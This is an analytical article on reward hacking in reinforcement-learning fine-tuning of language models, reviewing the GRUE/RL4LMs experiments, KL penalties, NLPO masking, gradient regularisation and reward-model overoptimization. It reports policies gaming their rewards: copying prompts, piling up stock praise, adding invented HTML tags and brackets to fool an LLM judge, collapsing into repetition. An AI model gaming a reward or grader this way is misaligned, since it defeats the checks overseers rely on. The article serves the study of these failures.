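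With the penalty, the models no longer simply copied the prompt, but their outputs still weren't proper sentences. For the sausage prompt, PPO produced "sausage in the kitchen on an apron" and NLPO produced "sausage cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat". For a prompt about badminton, PPO produced "the ball in the backhand and the competition player in the shuttlecock", which contains nearly all the given words, separated by short common words.

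The table below shows some of the test scores. CIDEr counts word sequences shared with the references and gives more weight to rare ones. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the sentences describe.

| Training and reward | CIDEr | SPICE | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5 | 6.20 | 0.115 | 91.1 |
| PPO on ROUGE-1 | 8.67 | 0.157 | 88.5 |
| PPO on CIDEr | 6.88 | 0.143 | 80.1 |
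| PPO on SPICE | 6.57 | 0.175 | 69.3 |
| NLPO on CIDEr | 3.96 | 0.103 | 49.6 |
| NLPO on SPICE | 4.69 | 0.168 | 57.0 |
| Supervised | 16.39 | 0.299 | 94.5 |
| Supervised, then PPO on METEOR | 16.80 | 0.295 | 97.7 |

NLPO trained on SPICE fits the pattern of reward hacking. Its SPICE score rose from 0.115 to 0.168, while CIDEr fell from 6.20 to 4.69 and METEOR from 0.203 to 0.156. These two drops are better evidence of harm than the steep fall in coverage. Untrained T5 gets 91 percent coverage by mostly copying its prompt, so a policy that stops copying can lose coverage while its writing improves.

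PPO trained on ROUGE-1 is a less obvious case, and the verdict depends on the baseline. Compared with untrained T5, it improved on CIDEr, SPICE and METEOR, so the reward seems to have helped. A comparison with the supervised model gives a different picture. On the validation prompts, the PPO policy scored higher than the supervised model on ROUGE-1, at 0.537 against 0.503, but far lower on most other metrics:

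| Validation metric | PPO on ROUGE-1 | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (the PPO reward) | 0.537 | 0.503 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0.093 | 0.175 |
| METEOR | 0.235 | 0.309 |
| CIDEr | 0.950 | 1.381 |
| SPICE | 0.318 | 0.443 |
| Average length in words | 7.2 | 10.9 |

The PPO policy earned a higher reward than the supervised model, but raters strongly preferred the supervised text. They gave it 4.39 for coherence and 4.21 for common sense, compared with 2.84 and 3.03 for PPO. They rated only one set of samples per algorithm, and the table of ratings does not list which reward was used for the PPO samples. The policy had improved on its starting point, but it reached a high ROUGE-1 score with short strings of the right words, and it might have scored even higher without writing better sentences.

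### Hacking or failed training?

NLPO trained on CIDEr ended with a CIDEr score of 3.96, down from 6.20 for the model it started from. Sifa and colleagues discuss results like this under reward hacking, writing that policies without a warm start hack their rewards despite the penalty for copying and task-specific metrics such as CIDEr. But a policy that hacks CIDEr should have a high CIDEr score, so this appears to be a failure to learn.

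Other runs support that reading. PPO trained on CIDEr reached a CIDEr score of 6.88, barely above the starting point, with a standard deviation of 1.22 across seeds. Both algorithms got higher CIDEr scores when they trained on ROUGE-1 instead. This was also true when training started from the supervised model, where PPO on CIDEr lowered the score from 16.39 to 15.50. CIDEr seems to have been a poor training signal on this task, possibly because it rewards rare word sequences. A weak policy seldom produces these, so most of its attempts would get similarly low scores and give the algorithm little to learn from.

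The software generated text differently in evaluation than in training, which may also have contributed. For evaluation, it switched to beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences and selects the most probable one.

The run could still be reward hacking, because the training reward included a deduction of 1 for copying as well as CIDEr. That deduction is large compared with CIDEr on the validation prompts, where the scale is smaller than in the test results and even the supervised model scores only 1.38. If training used the smaller scale, a policy could have increased its total reward by avoiding the deduction, even while its CIDEr score fell. The simplest way to avoid copying is to leave out some of the given words, and this policy left out half of them. In that case, it would have exploited a deduction that was meant to prevent hacking. The final scores can't distinguish this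 from a failure to learn, but a plot of the full training reward, with the deduction shown separately, would.

It is similarly unclear whether the prompt-copying is reward hacking. Untrained T5 already answers the sausage prompt by repeating it, so a policy that copies may have learned that copying earns reward, or may never have moved away from its starting behaviour. The KL penalty makes the second possibility more likely, because it pulls the policy back towards a model that copies. Sifa and colleagues also say that the penalty pushes the policy towards nonsense when the starting model is bad at the task. To count as reward hacking, the copying would have to become more frequent during training as the reward rose.

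### The contradiction over ToTTo

In ToTTo, the model receives a Wikipedia table with some cells highlighted and must describe those cells accurately in one sentence. Sifa and colleagues report that, without a warm start, the policy learned to repeat parts of its input, as it did on CommonGen.

The GRUE paper is inconsistent about ToTTo. The main text says that CommonGen and ToTTo appear "more prone to reward hacking" than the other tasks, but the summary table marks CommonGen as easily hackable and ToTTo as not. The table marks both as needing a warm start.

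The paper gives no threshold for "easily", so the ToTTo entry may be a mistake or may reflect a distinction the paper doesn't explain. Both statements could be true if ToTTo policies copied their input without earning much reward for it. Copying would then be a failure that a warm start fixes, not an exploit of the reward. Story questions are also listed as needing a warm start but not easily hackable, and the main text does not call that task prone to hacking.

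The metrics used for ToTTo leave room for an exploit. PARENT gives credit for words found in the table as well as in the reference, because a good description may mention facts that the reference omits. Copying cells could therefore earn part of the score. SacreBLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference, would give less credit for a bare list of cell contents, and BLEURT would probably rate it poorly too. Sifa and colleagues describe the copying directly, so GRUE can be cited for that behavior, but whether it counts as reward hacking is unsettled.

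### A drop that the average hides

Sifa and colleagues also mark summarisation as not easily hackable, but their scores include a possible sign of hacking. They ran PPO with METEOR as the reward, starting from untrained T5. METEOR rose from 0.256 to 0.301, while the held-out SummaCZS score, which measures agreement with the article, fell from 0.654 to 0.527.

The other rewards produced smaller drops. Sifa and colleagues ran PPO and NLPO on three rewards each without a warm start, and all six policies scored between 0.527 and 0.636 on SummaCZS, below the untrained model. After a warm start, all six scored between 0.722 and 0.743. Their claim that reinforcement learning produced factually consistent summaries therefore holds only for the warm-started policies.

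The drop is easy to miss in a combined score. GRUE summarises each task by averaging its metrics, and summarisation has seven task metrics. For PPO on METEOR, estimated factual consistency fell by 19 percent but the other six rose, so the plain average of all seven rose from 0.295 to 0.306. BERTScore, the naturalness metric, also rose slightly. Six of the task metrics count words or phrases shared with the same reference summary, so they tend to move together and outweigh the only metric that uses the article.

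This does not prove that the policy was hacking METEOR. The SummaCZS score is a neural network's estimate, and raters gave summaries from the PPO-trained model about the same quality score as those from the untrained model (3.76 and 3.69), though they did not have to read the whole article. But a higher reward came with lower factual consistency, which the researchers could see only because they reported the metrics separately.

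### When the metrics share a blind spot

Held-out metrics work best when they use different information from the reward. Perplexity and counts of distinct word pairs exposed reward hacking in the film-review policy because neither depends on sentiment. SummaCZS exposed a problem in summarisation because it compares the summary with the article. A metric that measures nearly the same thing as the reward adds little. On CommonGen, a researcher who trained on ROUGE-1 and checked only ROUGE-L, CIDEr and METEOR against the untrained model would have seen every score rise.

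Most of the metrics do not test whether a sentence makes sense, although CommonGen was meant to measure common sense. Given the sausage prompt, the supervised model wrote "A man is cutting sausage on an apron in a kitchen," which omits the required word "hat." After further training with PPO, the warm-started policy wrote "A man cutting sausage from a hat on an apron in the kitchen." The new sentence improves coverage, and the overlap metrics give credit for "hat" if the references mention one, even though people don't cut sausage from hats. Although the warm-started PPO policy had higher coverage than the supervised model, raters gave it slightly lower marks for common sense.

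The naturalness metrics may reflect such a problem but understate it. On CommonGen's validation prompts, the supervised model had a BERTScore of 0.929 and PPO trained on ROUGE-1 had 0.896. That gap of 0.033 looks minor next to the gap of about 1.5 points in coherence that raters found between supervised and PPO text. Sifa and colleagues also used SPICE both as CommonGen's naturalness metric and as one of the rewards, so the benchmark had no separate naturalness score for policies trained on SPICE.

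Warm-started PPO trained on SPICE scored 0.458 on that metric on the validation prompts, compared with 0.443 for the supervised model. On the official test set, however, it scored 0.288, below the supervised model's 0.299. The small validation gain was therefore not reliable evidence of improvement, even on the metric used as the reward.

Simple baselines can reveal some of a metric's blind spots before training. The untrained copier's 91 percent coverage on CommonGen shows that coverage cannot distinguish copying from writing. For summarisation, Sifa and colleagues included a baseline that returns the first three sentences of the article. It scored 0.993 on SummaCZS and 0.333 on METEOR, higher than every trained model on both metrics. News articles usually open with their main points, so this is often a reasonable summary, but the baseline does not condense anything. A policy trained on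 METEOR could therefore learn to copy article openings without lowering its SummaCZS score. Researchers would need a metric that penalises copying, or a person who compares the summary with the article, to detect this.

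## Which constraints reduced reward hacking?

The KL penalty made by far the largest difference of the constraints that Sifa and colleagues tested on film reviews. Without it, the reward rose steeply and the text filled with stock praise. They also varied the strength of the penalty, the model it kept the policy close to, and the set of tokens the policy could choose from. Some settings with no obvious link to reward hacking, such as the discount factor and dropout, also affected the text.

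### How strong a KL penalty?

RL4LMs adjusts the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to keep the policy's divergence from the reference model near a target. Suppose the target is 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.100 and the measured divergence is 0.15. The relative error is 0.5, which the software clips to 0.2:

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{0.15-0.10}{0.10},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right) = 0.2, \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = 0.100 \times (1 + 0.2 \times 0.2) = 0.104.$$

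A divergence of 0.5 would also have given 0.104. Clipping stops one unusual batch from changing the penalty too much, but it also slows the adjustment. Doubling $\beta$ takes 18 increases in a row, and a film-review run has only 50 rounds, so a policy can stay above the target for much of its training.

Sifa and colleagues compared three targets with no penalty, using five random seeds for each. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

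| Target | PPO sentiment | PPO perplexity | PPO distinct word pairs | NLPO sentiment | NLPO perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.546 ± 0.022 | 33.1 | 0.297 | 0.564 ± 0.043 | 33.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 ± 0.022 | 33.8 | 0.286 | 0.582 ± 0.037 | 33.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 ± 0.012 | 33.8 | 0.278 | 0.611 ± 0.023 | 33.8 |
| No penalty | 0.838 ± 0.061 | 41.9 | 0.197 | 0.858 ± 0.029 | 41.4 |

Sifa and colleagues concluded that a target of 0.1 lets the policy drift too far and lose fluency, and that 0.02 or 0.05 is safer. The final scores give this little support. PPO's perplexity is the same at 0.05 and 0.1, and they used the 0.1 runs for their headline results. The share of distinct word pairs does fall at every step, so the text was becoming more repetitive before perplexity changed.

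The modest gains in the first three rows make sense given the penalty for drifting. If the target applies to each token, as the printed formula implies, then a policy at the target with $\beta$ at 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.01 per token, or 0.48 over a 48-token continuation, while the sentiment reward is at most 1.

Sentiment rises by more than 0.2 and perplexity by 8 points between a target of 0.1 and no penalty, the biggest gap in the experiment. Sifa and colleagues tested nothing in between on film reviews, although they used targets of 1.0 and 2.0 on CommonGen. Their results therefore show that some penalty helped, but not how weak it could be before hacking began.

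The method of estimating the divergence matters too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes a flaw in a common estimator. If the reference model assigns a token a hundred times the probability that the current policy does, the original estimator pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 99, and such large pushes make training unstable. The corrected version multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling. If the policy has not changed since sampling, the weight falls to $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. DeepSeek's developers also found that the best penalty strength varied by subject, and that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none.

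### Which model should the policy stay close to?

How much a KL penalty helps depends on how good its reference model is. On CommonGen, untrained T5 mostly repeats the list of words in its prompt. In an invented example, T5 is a thousand times more likely to output the bare list than a good sentence, and the list gets a reward of 0.56 while the sentence gets 0.90. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal policy raises the odds of the sentence over the list by a factor of $\exp(0.34/0.1)$, or about 30, but the list is still about 33 times more likely.

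Now suppose the reference is a supervised model under which the sentence is 100 times more likely than the list. With the same reward and $\beta$, the sentence becomes 3,000 times more likely than the list. A researcher could also fix the first run by lowering $\beta$, but that would weaken the penalty on every exploit of the reward.

This fits the copying on CommonGen and ToTTo, which mostly disappeared when the supervised model was the reference. Sifa and colleagues concluded that the supervised reference was critical for these tasks. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because a warm start also changes the policy's starting point. On CommonGen they also raised the initial $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01, halved the target and the number of training steps, and removed the deduction for copying. A cleaner test would start two runs from the supervised model and penalise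 one for drifting from raw T5 and the other for drifting from the supervised model.

A warm start did not replace the penalty. On film reviews, warm-started PPO reached a sentiment score of 0.626 and a perplexity of 35.0 with the penalty, and 0.796 and 42.9 without it. The text was somewhat more varied than it was without a warm start (0.233 distinct word pairs against 0.197), but perplexity was no better. A warm start also depends on a good supervised model. In casual conversation, policies without a warm start did better, which Sifa and colleagues attributed to a weak supervised model.

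The reference model can also change during training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced it with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals. In theory this only weakens the penalty. If each stage reaches its ideal policy, two stages give

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 \exp(r/\beta) \propto \pi_0 \exp(2r/\beta),$$

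which is the result of a single stage with half the coefficient.

In practice, resetting the reference model and lowering $\beta$ were not equivalent. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a separate, larger reward model. With resets, the share of summaries that beat the human-written one rose from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 54.1 to 70.2 percent for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lowering $\beta$ with a fixed reference model could not match the Pythia result. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve with resets (82.5 percent before, 82.0 after).

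### Penalising steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to the shape of the reward. They argue that many exploits sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the output would lose the high score. For instance, a wrong answer may have odd formatting that happens to confuse an automatic judge. Where the reward is flatter, similar outputs get similar scores, and the reward model is more likely to be right. When they kept training after the reward had levelled off, the gradient and the reward model's errors on the policy's current outputs both shrank.

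They then turned this into a constraint of its own, gradient regularisation, which subtracts the squared size of the gradient from the objective:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\gamma$ is the strength of the new term, not the discount factor. To estimate the term's effect, the software computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one mathematics experiment, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

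The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The rule-based reward checked the final answer and its format. The judge was a small language model that received the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5.

| Model size and reward | Before training | No constraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
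| 1.5 billion, rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The last row shows the clearest case of reward hacking. Without a constraint, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent, a collapse that the KL penalty prevented. In the corresponding runs with the smaller model, the policy added superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge's grades rose sharply. Under the rule-based reward, which is harder to exploit, the penalty brought no benefit, and the smaller model scored 8 points lower with it. This helps explain why the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for rewards of this kind, though Ackermann and colleagues note that the Kimi team kept it for stability.

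Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but only its inventors have reported these results, and they repeated runs with different seeds only for the smaller model. Their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. They also warn that the method could favour exploits that are not sharp. The stock film recommendations may be an exploit of that kind, since "a must see", "highly recommended" and dozens of similar phrases all score highly with a sentiment classifier.

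### How NLPO masks tokens

Sifa and colleagues designed NLPO because they suspected that the sheer size of the vocabulary made reinforcement learning unstable. The procedure adds a mask to PPO:

1. The software copies the current policy and freezes the copy for $\mu$ iterations.
2. At each token, it ranks the vocabulary by the copy's probabilities and keeps the smallest set whose total exceeds $p$.
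3. It sets the current policy's probability for every other token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
4. It samples the next token from what remains.
5. It scores the finished text, subtracts the KL penalty, and updates the policy and value network as PPO does.
6. After $\mu$ iterations, it makes a fresh copy.

Consider an invented vocabulary of five tokens that might follow "The film is", with $p$ at 0.9.

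| Token | Frozen copy | Kept? | Current policy | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.45 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| moving | 0.25 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| long | 0.15 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| uneven | 0.10 | Yes | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| recommended | 0.05 | No | 0.30 | 0 |

The first three tokens have a combined probability of 0.85 in the frozen copy, so the set must include a fourth token to pass 0.9. Training on other reviews has raised the current policy's probability for "recommended" to 0.30, but the mask still blocks it.

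This protection lasts only until NLPO next copies the current policy to make a new mask. In the current policy, the probabilities of "superb", "recommended" and "moving" add up to 0.92, so the new mask keeps these three, which allows the stock phrase, and blocks "long" and "uneven", the only two words that aren't praise. The KL penalty's reference is fixed, whereas NLPO's mask follows the policy a few iterations behind. This fits the results without a KL penalty, where NLPO drifted about as far as PPO.

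Sifa and colleagues varied $p$ and $\mu$ separately on film reviews, holding $p$ at 0.9 or $\mu$ at 20 while they changed the other.

| Setting | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.1$ | 0.579 ± 0.021 | 32.5 |
| $p = 0.3$ | 0.588 ± 0.019 | 32.5 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 0.588 ± 0.010 | 32.4 |
| $p = 0.7$ | 0.619 ± 0.013 | 32.4 |
| $p = 0.9$, $\mu = 20$ | 0.637 ± 0.013 | 32.7 |
| $\mu = 1$ | 0.594 ± 0.018 | 32.7 |
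| $\mu = 10$ | 0.622 ± 0.014 | 32.7 |
| $\mu = 50$ | 0.603 ± 0.015 | 33.4 |

A strict mask kept the reward low. At $p = 1$ nothing is masked and NLPO becomes PPO, which scored 0.605 in the matching runs, so a loose mask worked best, ahead of no mask. The best $\mu$ was also an intermediate value. If an iteration is one of the run's 50 rounds, then at $\mu = 50$ the mask comes from GPT-2 as it was before RL training for the whole run. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these runs, which all kept the KL penalty, so the mask affected reward more than fluency.

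### Did NLPO beat PPO?

Sifa and colleagues claim in their abstract that NLPO is more stable and performs better than earlier methods. Their headline film-review scores are 0.611 ± 0.023 for NLPO and 0.602 ± 0.012 for PPO, a difference smaller than either standard deviation. The two methods had the same perplexity.

Other tables in the paper are more favorable to NLPO. In the ablation above, NLPO scores 0.637 and PPO scores 0.605, and NLPO's perplexity is slightly lower. Different settings may explain the discrepancy. The paper lists a $\mu$ of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99 for film reviews, while the better score comes from a $\mu$ of 20 and a discount factor of 0.95. But 0.637 is also the highest score from a search over NLPO's own two settings, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate an advantage.

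The evidence on stability is also mixed. At each of the three KL targets, NLPO's sentiment scores varied more between seeds than PPO's, with a standard deviation 1.7 to 2 times as large. NLPO's scores varied less than PPO's without a KL penalty and in the runs with a discount factor of 0.95. These standard deviations are imprecise because they come from only five seeds.

Human ratings on film reviews showed no significant difference between the two algorithms. NLPO scored 3.61 for sentiment and 3.49 for coherence, while PPO scored 3.58 and 3.46 (p = 0.9 for both comparisons). After a warm start, NLPO scored 3.73 for sentiment and PPO scored 3.64, a gap of 0.09 that the paper reports as significant (p = 0.035). The same table gives p = 0.404 for a gap of 0.177 between penalised NLPO and the supervised model. The paper used Tukey's test, which applies one estimate of noise to all pairs, so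 with 300 ratings per model a larger gap should always have a smaller p-value. Either the warm-started models were analysed separately or the table contains an error. If individual ratings vary by about a point, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.08.

On CommonGen, the mask seems to have hurt performance when the policy started from raw T5. In the table of test-set CIDEr scores, the supervised model scored 16.39.

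| Reward in training | PPO | NLPO | Warm-started PPO | Warm-started NLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 8.67 | 6.96 | 16.23 | 16.21 |
| Average of three ROUGE scores | 8.21 | 7.55 | 16.07 | 16.35 |
| METEOR | 7.25 | 8.67 | 16.80 | 16.57 |
| SPICE | 6.57 | 4.69 | 16.21 | 15.75 |
| CIDEr | 6.88 | 3.96 | 15.50 | 15.74 |

Without a warm start, NLPO did worse on four of the five rewards. Sifa and colleagues offer the good explanation that a copy of a policy that can't do the task will mask the wrong tokens. With a warm start, the two algorithms perform similarly, and neither is consistently better.

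Later work has done little to settle the matter. *RRHF* (2023), which trains a model to rank responses by their reward, claims to beat both PPO and NLPO on film reviews. Its figures for those two algorithms match those of Sifa and colleagues to three decimal places, so they appear to be copied rather than reproduced. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024), which covers generating paraphrases that mislead classifiers, repeats the argument about large vocabularies in an appendix on NLPO and PPO but adds no new measurements. The film-review task has stayed in use more than NLPO has. *PITA* (2025), which steers a model while it writes instead of retraining it, still used the task and reported KL divergence beside the sentiment score.

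### Discount, dropout and sampling

The discount factor determines how much of the final score reaches the early tokens. In a continuation of 48 tokens, the first token is 47 steps from the reward. At a discount of 0.95 it receives about 9 percent of the final score, at 0.99 about 62 percent, and at 1.0 all of it. At 0.5, all but the last few tokens receive practically none of the score.

| Discount | PPO sentiment | PPO perplexity | NLPO sentiment | NLPO perplexity |
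|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 35.9 | 0.490 | 37.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.605 | 33.5 | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.651 | 41.0 | 0.624 | 43.7 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the policies barely improved on untrained GPT-2, which scored 0.489. At 1.0, fluency fell sharply under both algorithms, and NLPO gained no reward. Sifa and colleagues therefore recommend 0.95. Current practice does not follow this advice. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and Ackermann and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action. The results came from 48-token film reviews written by a small GPT-2 and may not apply to other settings, or later methods may have achieved stability by other means.

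Dropout and sampling can both interfere with PPO's probability ratio, which should start at 1. Dropout changes which parts of the network are active on each pass, so a token might have a probability of 0.10 during generation and 0.13 when the software recomputes it. The ratio is then 1.3 before training has changed the weights. This probably contributed to the diverging losses that Sifa and colleagues saw with dropout. They advise turning dropout off and using the same sampling method in training and testing.

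Masking can create the same fault. In the five-token example, the policy samples "superb" with a masked probability of 0.60. If the training software ignores the mask, it computes 0.42, and the ratio starts at 0.70. This is below PPO's lower clipping limit of 0.80, so if "superb" has a negative advantage, PPO clips the update as if the token's probability had already fallen far enough, and does not lower it.

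DeepSeek's developers met this problem in GRPO, which uses the same ratio. Like Sifa and colleagues, they wanted to keep very unlikely tokens out of training, so they sampled only from the top of the distribution. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a fix called Keep Sampling Mask, which saves the mask from generation and reapplies it when computing the current probabilities. The developers report that this helped the model stay in a consistent language, but they give no figures. It is the most similar method to NLPO in a recent large model, though its mask comes from the policy that generated the text and is meant to keep the ratio correct.

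The training software addresses two related mismatches between the model when it writes responses and the model when it trains on them. The model routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the software reuses the same routes in training. The software also discards low-scoring responses whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them.

### Does the algorithm matter?

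Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They count seventeen algorithms, although their results table has eighteen rows. The comparison does not include NLPO. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless replies. Every algorithm started from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, fine-tuned for the task. For summarisation, they did separate runs with a learned reward model and with a formula that combined ROUGE with a length penalty. For the replies, they used only a learned reward.

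Each algorithm got the same computing budget. The researchers tried three values each for the learning rate, the weight of the KL term, and one setting specific to the algorithm. The project took more than 3,500 training runs. They selected the best runs using reward and ROUGE together, then used a larger Gemma model as a judge to compare each selected model with the supervised model on 200 prompts. The table shows how often the judge preferred the selected model.

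| Algorithm | How it learns | Summaries | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Compares a group of outputs for one prompt | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | Learns directly from pairs of better and worse outputs | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | Reinforces outputs that beat the expected reward | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | A variant of DPO with a different loss | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | Imitates the best of several outputs | 68% | 58% |
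| REINFORCE | Reinforces outputs in proportion to reward | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | Limits each update by clipping | 58% | 59% |
| DQN | Estimates the value of each possible next token | 35% | 42% |

The choice of algorithm clearly made some difference, since DQN left the model worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. The order near the top is much less certain. With 200 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so GRPO's lead over the next three algorithms on summaries could be luck. Its 17-point lead over PPO is less likely to be luck. Rankings also changed with the task. IPO tied for second on summaries but did no better than chance on replies.

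Another weakness is the judge, which Spangher and colleagues report is 70 percent accurate. If its errors were random, even a model that was better every time would win only 70 percent of comparisons, yet GRPO won 75 percent. Sampling error could explain the higher figure, or the judge may be more accurate when the difference in quality is large. The judge could also favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model, since both belong to the Gemma family.

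Spangher and colleagues suggest that researchers should restrict either the size of updates or the distance from the supervised model, because doing both may hold the policy back too much. Their best runs mostly used the lowest learning rate they tried, which supports keeping updates small. There is less evidence for a weak KL term. Among the best settings they list for sixteen algorithms in the three experiments, the weakest KL weight appears 17 times, the middle one 16 and the strongest 15. GRPO's best summarisation run with the learned reward used the strongest weight.

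PPO's middling rank may reflect tuning as much as the algorithm. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that PPO with a small batch made a model worse than its supervised starting point on one set of programming problems, and that normalising the advantages made training more stable. Spangher and colleagues did not include batch size in their search. In *AgentArk* (2026), PPO and GRPO used identical fixed rewards and finished within 0.7 percentage points of each other on every test.

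The algorithms differ more reliably in machine time than in quality. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an open chat model, found PPO slightly worse than DPO in a comparison without much tuning. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used fourteen times as much machine time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) focused on the preference data, the reward model and the prompts rather than the details of the algorithm.

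None of these comparisons measured how often each algorithm led to reward hacking. Spangher and colleagues did find that some policies earned artificially high rewards by collapsing into repetition. One responded to a summary request by repeating the fragment "increa", but they don't identify the algorithm or reward that produced this output. Even a summary they present as good reads "idk where future going career related.Been with my amazing girlfriend 2 yrs", with no space between the sentences. A learned reward model or a length penalty might well favour such compressed writing, but a win rate from another Gemma model cannot show whether readers would.

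## What happens when the reward is itself learned from human preferences?

Most rewards in RL4LMs are formulas or ready-made classifiers. But in one experiment, Sifa and colleagues asked people which of two outputs they preferred and trained a reward model on the answers, as developers of chat models do. The resulting policy did slightly better than one trained on a formula. In the same year, OpenAI researchers published the main evidence on a separate question, whether a policy keeps improving when it trains longer against a learned reward.

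### A reward from 417 comparisons

The task was CommonGen, where the model writes a sentence from a list of words. For prompts in the training set, Sifa and colleagues sampled one sentence from the supervised model and one from the same model after NLPO training. For each of 417 pairs, three crowdworkers chose the sentence with better common sense and fluency. Their agreement was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, fifty times as many as the policy, then learned to predict the majority's choice.

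This reward model reached an AUC of 69.5 percent on test data. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen preferred sentence above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 50 percent. The reward model had learned something about the workers' preferences, but it still misranked about three in ten such pairs.

Sifa and colleagues then trained two policies from the supervised model. One had METEOR, a word-overlap formula, as its only reward, and the other had a reward that used the preference model. On test prompts, crowdworkers preferred the second policy's sentence in 682 cases and the first policy's in 587. The share is

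$$\frac{682}{682+587} \approx 0.537,$$

or about 54 percent. Sifa and colleagues report p < 0.01 against an even split, which is correct if all 1,269 judgements are independent. They probably aren't, since 1,269 is three times 423, which suggests three votes on each of 423 pairs. If those votes agreed about as much as in the first round, the standard error grows by a quarter, the p-value rises to about 0.03, and the true share could be anywhere from 50 to 57 percent.

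A few hundred comparisons produced a reward that was probably a little better than METEOR, on one task and from a good starting model. The result doesn't show how much either policy improved on the supervised model. It also covers only one point in training, and the policy that was ahead then could fall behind later.

### A gold reward model in place of people

To follow a policy through training, researchers have to judge its output at many points, and paying people to do so is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model:

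1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the gold reward.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same instruction, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they held out a tenth.
3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
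4. They optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy reward and the gold reward.

The policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that this starting policy scored zero on average, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty except in a single experiment. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n leaves the model's parameters alone, but the responses it keeps follow a different distribution from the responses the model writes. The divergence between the two has an exact formula:

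$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They took the square root because KL behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

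Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means the gain erodes sooner.

For best-of-n with illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, where the slope of the curve, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. The reward falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta = 5$.

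| Responses per prompt (n) | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.0 | 0 |

In this example, sampling 16 responses achieves about four fifths of the possible gain. Losing the whole gain would take 200 billion responses to a single prompt, so best-of-n is fairly safe in ordinary use. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. This test provides stronger evidence for the formula than fitting a curve after seeing all the results.

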